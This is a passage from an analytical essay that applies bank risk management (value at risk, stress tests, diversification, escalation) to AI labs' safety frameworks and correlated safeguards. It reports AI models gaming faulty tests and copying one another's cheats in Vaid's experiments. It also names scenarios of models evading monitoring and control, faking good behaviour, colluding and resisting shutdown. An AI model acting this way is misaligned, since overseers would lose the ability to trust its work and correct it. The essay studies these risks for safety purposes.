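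Now suppose a lab's board wants the yearly probability of a catastrophe to be below 1 in 1,000. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe would be 0.999 to the power *n*. To rule out a probability that high with 95 per cent confidence, the lab needs a quiet period so long that it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

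0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994 years

A board that accepted more risk would still have to wait too long. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1 per cent takes about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out one above 10 per cent takes 29. Five such years are hardly reassuring, since a lab with a 10 per cent yearly risk would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but labs release a major model every few months, and each one could change it. Pooling the records of ten labs would cut a wait of 3,000 years to 300, but only if the labs were equally dangerous and their accidents unrelated.

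A lab can still backtest the steps that lead to a catastrophe. It can count how often users get past a model's refusals, or check whether models that score higher on hacking tests break into more systems in practice. Campos and colleagues suggest using records of customer activity to track incidents after a release. If criminals succeeded more often than the lab had forecast, it would learn within months that its estimates were too optimistic. It would still not know the probability of the catastrophe, because the last steps would never have happened.

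### Indicators in place of prices

In a framework published in February 2025, Campos and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for labs, similar to the one banks use. It starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. If a lab cannot quantify the severity, it can describe a scenario and give a number only for the probability. One of their examples is a maximum 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

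They think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Without such a regulator, a lab would set and publish its own figure, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

A lab can't directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so it needs measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a signal of how high the risk is, usually a model's score on a test. It can also come from outside the lab, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a signal of how well the protections work, such as how many times a month users get round a model's refusals. Each has a threshold, and if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet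 its own.

Once a lab has fixed any two of its risk tolerance, the level of danger and the level of protection, the third follows. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, the lab must maintain "security level 3" against theft of the model. The rule is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

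The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a rule could work. It ignores misuse by the lab's own customers and assumes that the damage can happen only if criminals steal the model. The chance of damage is then the chance of theft multiplied by the chance that the thieves cause the damage once they have the model.

| Cybench score | Chance that thieves cause $500 million in damage in a year | Highest acceptable chance of theft in a year |
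|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 2% |

A lab that can't get the chance of theft below 10 per cent may keep the model that scores 60 per cent, but may not build the one that scores 80. If it builds that model anyway, its real tolerance has become 2.5 per cent a year, as the table shows. Campos and colleagues expect labs to face this problem often. Few protections exist for the worst risks, so in practice a lab can vary only how capable its models are. When it can't reach the required KCI, it has to pause development.

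They also compare the tolerance to a budget. A lab that wanted its models to excel at programming could allocate more of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and less to something else, much as a bank's board allocates more of its VaR to bonds. Developers can do most of the work before the final training run, because they can roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing power they will use. This leaves time to build protections before they face the pressure of a release date.

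The middle column of the table is the weak point. A bank calculates that kind of number from prices. A lab would have to ask experts. For instance, it might ask which hacking task a model must be able to do before a criminal gang's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rises by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that establishing such links is still difficult. But critics can correct a poor estimate once a lab writes it down, unlike an unstated feeling about what is safe.

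### The tiers OpenAI uses

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they scored had stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. Several had described the severity. xAI wrote of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said how likely such harm would have to be for it to stop. No company had set a measurable target for its protections, such as a maximum rate at which users get past refusals.

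OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three kinds of risk.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equal to public sources, or useful technical help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but less well than experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
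| 2 | Lets small groups scale up, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Lets people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

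The tiers are less useful than a bank's limits in one respect, because they only rank risks. A risk manager can add a bond desk's VaR to a share desk's, or compare them. The tiers don't show whether a model in tier 2 for cyberattacks is as dangerous as one in tier 2 for biological weapons, or how much worse tier 3 is. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for all three kinds of risk. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the published document gives no figure for what is acceptable.

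OpenAI measures tier 2 for weapons against the tools that people had in 2021. This fixed date is more useful than it looks, because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already available, a series of small steps could make weapons much easier to build without any single model crossing the threshold. Tier 1 for cyberattacks has no fixed date, so the same level of help could count for less every year as public tools improve.

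OpenAI has no tiers for a fourth kind of risk, harmful manipulation. It considers its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except on self-improvement. A model good enough at evading detection to belong in tier 2 might hide that ability from the testers.

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, starting with test scores. It treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This approach is cautious, but because it relies on judgment, the same people could reach the opposite conclusion from the same scores, whereas a risk manager who sees a VaR of $6 million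 against a limit of $5 million can only conclude that the trader has exceeded the limit.

### Attempts to put probabilities on harm

Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to supply the missing numbers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They split each attack into steps and asked human experts how an AI system with a given score on Cybench or a similar test would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The experts answered in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Language models playing the role of experts also gave estimates. The researchers then simulated each attack many times, drawing every uncertain number from its range, to get a spread of outcomes instead of a single figure.

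The spread in the experts' estimates matters because errors multiply across the steps of an attack. If an attack has five steps and the experts could be wrong by a factor of two on each, the final probability could be too high or too low by a factor of 32. A board with a tolerance of 1 per cent would learn little from an estimate of 1 per cent if the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 32 per cent. The board could still learn which step contributes most to the uncertainty and pay for better evidence on that step.

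For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent.

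These numbers are in the form a risk tolerance needs, and a lab can use them to compare the danger with the value of a safeguard. But the experts had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, and tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts may also be wrong about an epidemic, though probably nobody else has better numbers.

Anthropic mostly states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe harmful tendencies that appear everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. The report supports this with four narrower claims, two using "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely". To check whether these four weaker claims support the stronger one, a reader needs to know what probability each phrase stands for and how far the claims rest on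 separate evidence.

### Stress tests and effective challenge

Banks also use stress tests for events that are too rare to estimate. The risk department assumes that such an event has happened and calculates how much the bank would lose, without having to say how likely the event is. In the scenario for the Federal Reserve's 2025 test of large banks, unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third.

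Stress testing should work better in AI labs than value at risk (VaR) because it doesn't require loss data. A lab could assume that a thief has copied its best model, or that customers have found a way to remove all the refusals, and work out what harm would follow and how soon staff would notice. It could also start from a disaster and work backwards to find every way it could happen, as nuclear engineers do with diagrams called fault trees. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the scenarios, and a research team that wants to release its model is unlikely to choose one that would stop the release.

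A VaR calculation is itself a model and can be wrong, which is why American bank regulators ask for "effective challenge". They issued guidance on managing this danger, known as SR 11-7, in 2011 and replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says officials expect the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

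According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, the independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get it changed. They should examine its assumptions before anyone uses it and compare its results with real outcomes afterwards. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison also tests that judgement. The bank should assess its models together as well as individually, because several may share a mistaken assumption.

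At a lab, someone outside the research team would challenge the reasoning that leads from a test score to a conclusion about danger. They would ask, for example, why the threshold on Cybench is 60 per cent rather than 40, and would have the authority to change it. The guidance uses "model" to mean a method of producing numerical estimates, and in a footnote the regulators exclude generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast.

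Regulators have loosened the guidance in some ways. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2, and regulators now hold that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk department. A lab could cite that position to argue that it needs no separate department. Kelly, a former bank regulator, views the change more favourably in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*. Kelly argues that the old guidance's detailed examples had encouraged box-ticking to please supervisors, and notes that supervisors can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe. Labs could also copy a practice Kelly describes, in which a bank runs a "challenger" model alongside its main one and switches if the challenger keeps doing better. A lab could have a second team estimate the same risk separately and ask both teams to explain any large difference.

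### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, and one became known as the London Whale because the positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

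In January 2012 the unit's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. This gave them room to add to those positions, and over the first three months of the year the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

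An analyst in the unit had built the new model. Staff ran it by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices seem less volatile than they were. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, which it never did. SR 11-7 was then about nine months old. JPMorgan employed people to challenge models, but they lacked either the persistence or the standing to get this one fixed.

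There were other warnings besides VaR. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's various limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers often raised the limit or questioned the measurement when they should have questioned the trades. In February another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the unit thought the numbers looked like "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old VaR model, which put the unit's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million, compared with $67 million under the newer model.

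The traders' unit could get round its limits by having either the limit raised or the measured risk lowered. The second is harder to spot, because someone has to sign off on a higher limit, while a new model that lowers the measured risk can look like a technical improvement and sometimes is one.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A lab can also change its limits and measurements, and Anthropic has done both, though in public. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would pause training a model if the model became as capable as one that needed stronger security before that security was ready.

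The promise was always less firm than it sounded. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy, which the board could approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. In a footnote, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

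Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own. That list includes security strong enough to stop most government-backed thieves. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

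The company's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in the announcement that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strongest security would probably need their help. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

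That last point separates the rewrite from JPMorgan's new VaR model. Anthropic openly withdrew a promise when it could have kept the wording and weakened the measurement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies. They were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive response. The traders in London had much the same reason to prefer a lower VaR.

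Williams and Freund, however, think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it would have been costly. The new policy replaces it with regular Risk Reports and a public "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals. For the most part, Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

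A lab can change its own limits, whereas a bank trader's limit is set by directors who also answer to supervisors. This is the main difference between the two. For risks to the public, the risk-taker is the whole lab, including its board. Anthropic added one internal check, which requires the board and the trust to both explicitly approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies create anyway.

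Anthropic has since changed the measurement as well. In 2025 it had one threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept only the higher one, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to the change log in version 3.4, Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. It still listed version 3.4 as the current policy in early December.

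On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, even under the narrower definition (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. The company declared a breach before any single model had clearly caused one, which is the opposite of what the London traders did.

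The declaration also committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the 2025 policy, which required at least security against theft by governments for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to research stronger security, record and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour more systematically and report the results. This supports Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since a company will more readily admit to crossing a line when the consequences are small. The change also means that the admission does less to protect people.

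## Diversification: when several safeguards are safer than one

Diversification means spreading money over risks that seldom cause losses together. It allowed the bank's trading limits to add up to more than its total limit. AI labs count on a similar effect when they put several safeguards around a model, which engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to this approach. How much safety a lab gains from it depends on how often its safeguards fail at the same time.

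### How correlation sets a floor

Suppose an investor splits some money equally among *n* shares. The variance of a share's return, σ², measures how widely the return scatters around its average, and the square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation. The correlation between two shares, ρ, is 0 if they move independently and 1 if they always move in step. If every share has the same variance and every pair the same correlation, the portfolio's variance has *n* terms for the shares and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, each multiplied by 1/*n*²:

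variance = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As the investor adds shares, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches ρσ². No number of extra shares can push it lower. For shares with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, the portfolio's standard deviation is:

| Number of shares | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 13.8% | 18.4% |
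| 25 | 4% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| 100 | 2% | 11.1% | 17.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 11.0% | 17.9% |

With a correlation of 0.3, an investor who already has 25 shares gains almost nothing from another 75, and would do better to find one investment that moves differently. The investor also has to estimate the correlation and may get it wrong. The firms with overlapping mortgage holdings in 2007 had in effect planned for one of the correlations in this table and then faced a different one.

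### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

A lab worries more about the chance that every safeguard fails at once than about variance. Suppose a criminal wants a model's help with an attack. The lab has trained the model to refuse, a separate filter screens requests, and staff watch for abuse and close accounts. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time.

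Nuclear engineers have learned to distrust this calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. One of the NRC's handbooks describes a simple way to allow for them, the beta factor model. It splits each component's failure probability, Q, into a part that affects only that component and a part, β, that disables the whole group:

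Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, β is 0.2. The shared part is then 0.2 × 10% = 2%, and the separate part is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. All three safeguards fail if the shared cause strikes or if three separate failures coincide:

2% + (8%)³ ≈ 2% + 0.05% ≈ 2.05%

That is about twenty times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the joint rate below the shared 2 per cent, just as adding similar assets cannot bring the portfolio's variance below ρσ². A fourth safeguard would only lower the joint rate to 2.004 per cent, and halving the separate failure rates of the existing three would lower it to 2.006. Halving the shared failure rate would lower it to about 1.05 per cent, so such a lab should spend its money on finding out what its safeguards have in common.

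The beta factor model is crude, since a shared cause may disable only two safeguards out of three. The handbook suggests it when information about common causes is scarce, as it is in AI labs. The handbook also warns that components can share a design, an environment or a maintenance routine. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on two kinds of backup water pump, one driven by a motor and the other by a turbine. Driving the pumps differently had not helped, because the pumps themselves had similar parts. A lab could make the same mistake by buying filters from two companies that trained them on the same examples of dangerous requests.

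Unlike pump engineers, labs also face attackers who deliberately look for a weakness the safeguards share. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a set of safeguards around small, older models stopped fewer attacks in combination than tests of the individual safeguards had implied.

### What a lab can diversify

Besides its safeguards, a lab can diversify its approaches to safety research, the models it uses to check other models, and its sources of revenue.

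Revenue is the most familiar case. If a lab earns 70 per cent of its income from a coding assistant and has to withdraw it for three months, it loses 17.5 per cent of a year's revenue. If the assistant brought in 20 per cent of income, the lab would lose only 5 per cent, and an executive would find it much easier to approve the withdrawal. But a lab may run all its products on the same model, in which case having many products gives little protection against a fault that forces the lab to withdraw them all. It would help more to keep an older model ready, so that the lab could still earn revenue from customers willing to use a worse model.

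Research approaches are harder to diversify because the cheap ones resemble one another. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each of them. Five of the techniques are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
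- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
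|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
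| Developers won't accept much cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

The three techniques on the left are easy to add to the way labs already train models, but the same five conditions could defeat all of them. A lab that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent safeguards would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness in the table, so Dung and Mai think the pair is promising if researchers can make debate work in practice and combine it with existing training. The other two techniques they examined also share few weaknesses with the popular ones, but would reduce performance so much that competing labs are unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for these two.

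Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" in their table means that the technique could fail under that condition. The table does not show how likely the condition is, so it cannot give a value for β, but it can still change what a lab funds. Suppose a lab's main safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. The lab could add one that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the main one has also failed, or one that fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the main one. The first pair would fail together 5 per cent of the time and the second pair 3 per cent, so the less reliable safeguard is the better addition. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that a lab could change how it trains its models if, for example, the models began to resist being shut down.

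### Models that check other models

People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so a lab may use other models to check it, hoping that models from different companies will catch different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A lab that upgrades all its checkers may therefore make them more likely to miss the same mistakes. The paper also found that a model grading weaker models gave them too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have chosen too.

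Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such overlap costs. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, where *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors:

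effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ [1 + 8 × 0.391] ≈ 2.2

This is the inverse of the bracket in the portfolio formula, and it has an upper limit instead of a lower one. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

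A lab can get more out of such a panel by using disagreement as a signal for human review instead of counting votes. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on about 29 of them. If people had settled the other 681 questions correctly, only those 29 errors would have got through, compared with 280 under majority voting. However, people would have had to review about two-thirds of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also shows that majority voting can waste correct answers. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.

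Errors that all evaluators share remain difficult to handle. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that averaging does not remove such errors and that they cannot be seen in the evaluators' scores. Adding people may help, because they seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable. Comparing sentences is also very different from spotting a dangerous plan, and some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But if more accurate models make more similar errors, newer judges are unlikely to be much more independent.

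In an experiment published in 1986, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent ones would have, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. AI-written programs have the same weakness. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of twelve models found that a majority vote among five versions brought less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. The vote still helped, so a lab shouldn't drop a second safeguard merely because it overlaps with the first.

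### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also start to fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past it. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned whatever the test expected.

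When agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Suppose a lab relies on at least one of three agents staying honest. If the agents work separately, all three cheat about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.07³). If the first cheats 7 per cent of the time and each of the others then copies it 94 per cent of the time, all three cheat about 6 per cent of the time.

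Catching the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The habit could also carry over to a new problem. When agents were given one with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

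Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11 to 30 per cent. Cheating occurred among 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share to 12 per cent. The timing of warnings mattered. In the team experiments, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already listed it as accepted.

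This kind of correlation comes from how the agents are connected, which a lab can change without retraining anything. It can stop checkers from reading one another's verdicts, accept work only after hidden tests, and start a fresh agent for each task. Mixing models might also help. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a lab would have to test the models it uses. Vaid's first 14 experiments all used a single OpenAI model, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

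### Links between labs

A lab that diversified everything under its own control would still have much in common with its competitors. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists these links as part of a proposal to supervise labs somewhat as regulators supervise banks:

- base architectures and model checkpoints (saved copies of partly or fully trained models)
- training data
- cloud and computing providers
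- test suites, and the software frameworks that turn models into agents
- tools from outside suppliers
- staff who move from one lab to another

Mehta compares the links between AI labs to the loans banks make to one another and the assets they hold in common, through which one bank's trouble reaches the rest. If several labs use the same test suite, they will all miss the dangers it misses, and their agreement that a model is safe will look like stronger evidence than it is. Mehta proposes that a central coordinator watch for signs of such links that a single lab could not see in its own records, such as the same method of getting past refusals working at two or more labs within a short period, or several labs crossing a dangerous threshold at about the same time.

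Nobody can yet calculate a correlation between labs. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements do not exist and that regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could measure how banks were connected. Until such measurements exist for labs, a lab shouldn't take much comfort from its competitors' clean records, which may not be independent evidence.

### Where spreading stops helping

Even independent risks can be a poor thing to spread if the largest losses are extreme enough. Suppose an insurer covers a risk for which the chance of a loss above *x* million dollars is 1/*x*. With $10 million of capital, it has a 10 per cent chance of ruin. It then swaps half of this risk for half of another that is independent but otherwise identical. The chance that its total loss exceeds *x* million becomes:

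1/x + ln(2x − 1) ÷ 2x²

For *x* = 10 this is about 11.5 per cent, so the swap makes ruin more likely. The insurer now pays only half of any loss, but it is exposed to two possible disasters, and half of either can be enough to ruin it. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that, for a family of such losses, spreading raises the chance of ruin however much capital the insurer holds.

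Their result can hold at every level of capital only if losses have an infinite average. Real losses have an upper bound, because there is a limited amount to destroy. But *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden) shows that similar results hold for bounded losses if the possible range is wide enough. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) uses extreme losses to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the whole market has enough capacity to share the risk. In its model, this refusal can arise when insurers also have limited liability, and a central agency may be needed to get them to share the risk.

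Adding safeguards against a danger avoids this problem, which comes from splitting the danger up. A second safeguard that sometimes works when the first has failed makes a catastrophe less likely, however large the catastrophe would be. Replacing one powerful model with ten slightly weaker ones is closer to the insurer's swap, because each of the ten might cause its own disaster.

An investor can also accept nine failures if the tenth company's profit makes up for the losses, but a lab can't offset an epidemic that kills millions with the good its other models do. If ten models each have an independent 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. A bank's individual trading limits can add up to more than its overall limit, but when a lab divides its board's tolerance for catastrophe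 among its models, the shares should add up to no more than the total.

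## Escalation: from a warning to a halt

A limit is useful only if news of a breach reaches someone who can act on it. Trading firms therefore decide in advance who hears about a breach, how soon, and who may order traders to reduce their positions.

The bond trader in the first example has a VaR of $4 million and a limit of $5 million. Many firms would call the $5 million a hard limit and set a soft limit below it, at perhaps $4.5 million. When the trader crosses the soft limit, the risk system notifies the trader, the head of the desk and the risk manager, usually that evening when it recalculates the day's positions. The trader doesn't have to sell, but does have to explain the position the next morning.

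A trader who buys past the hard limit without prior consent commits an active breach. This is a disciplinary matter, and the risk manager will normally want the excess sold the same day. In a passive breach, a volatile market has pushed the VaR over the limit without the trader buying anything. The firm may then allow a day or two to get back under the limit, because a hurried sale can cost more than a short wait.

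Only the person who set a limit, or someone above them, can grant an exception. The head of the desk can lend the trader some of the desk's unused allowance if the risk manager agrees. If the exception would take the desk over its own limit, the request goes to the head of bond trading and a more senior risk manager. If it would take the whole bank over its limit, the request goes to the CRO, the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An exception should have a size, a written reason and an expiry date, or it soon becomes the new limit, as happened under the London Whale's managers.

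If the trader refuses to sell, the risk manager goes to the CRO, who can block new trades or have another desk close the position. The risk department also decides when the trader may start buying again, once it understands why the breach happened. The details differ between firms.

### Ten days at Goldman Sachs, a year at Credit Suisse

In December 2006 Goldman Sachs's mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row. David Viniar, the finance chief, later told the New York Times that the sums were small. But Goldman compared its profits and losses every day with what its risk models implied, and the streak was odd enough to justify a meeting. About 15 people, including risk managers and the heads of trading desks, spent about three hours reviewing the firm's positions. The traders thought the market would get worse before it got better, so the group decided to reduce the firm's exposure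 to mortgages, and Goldman lost far less than its rivals when the market collapsed.

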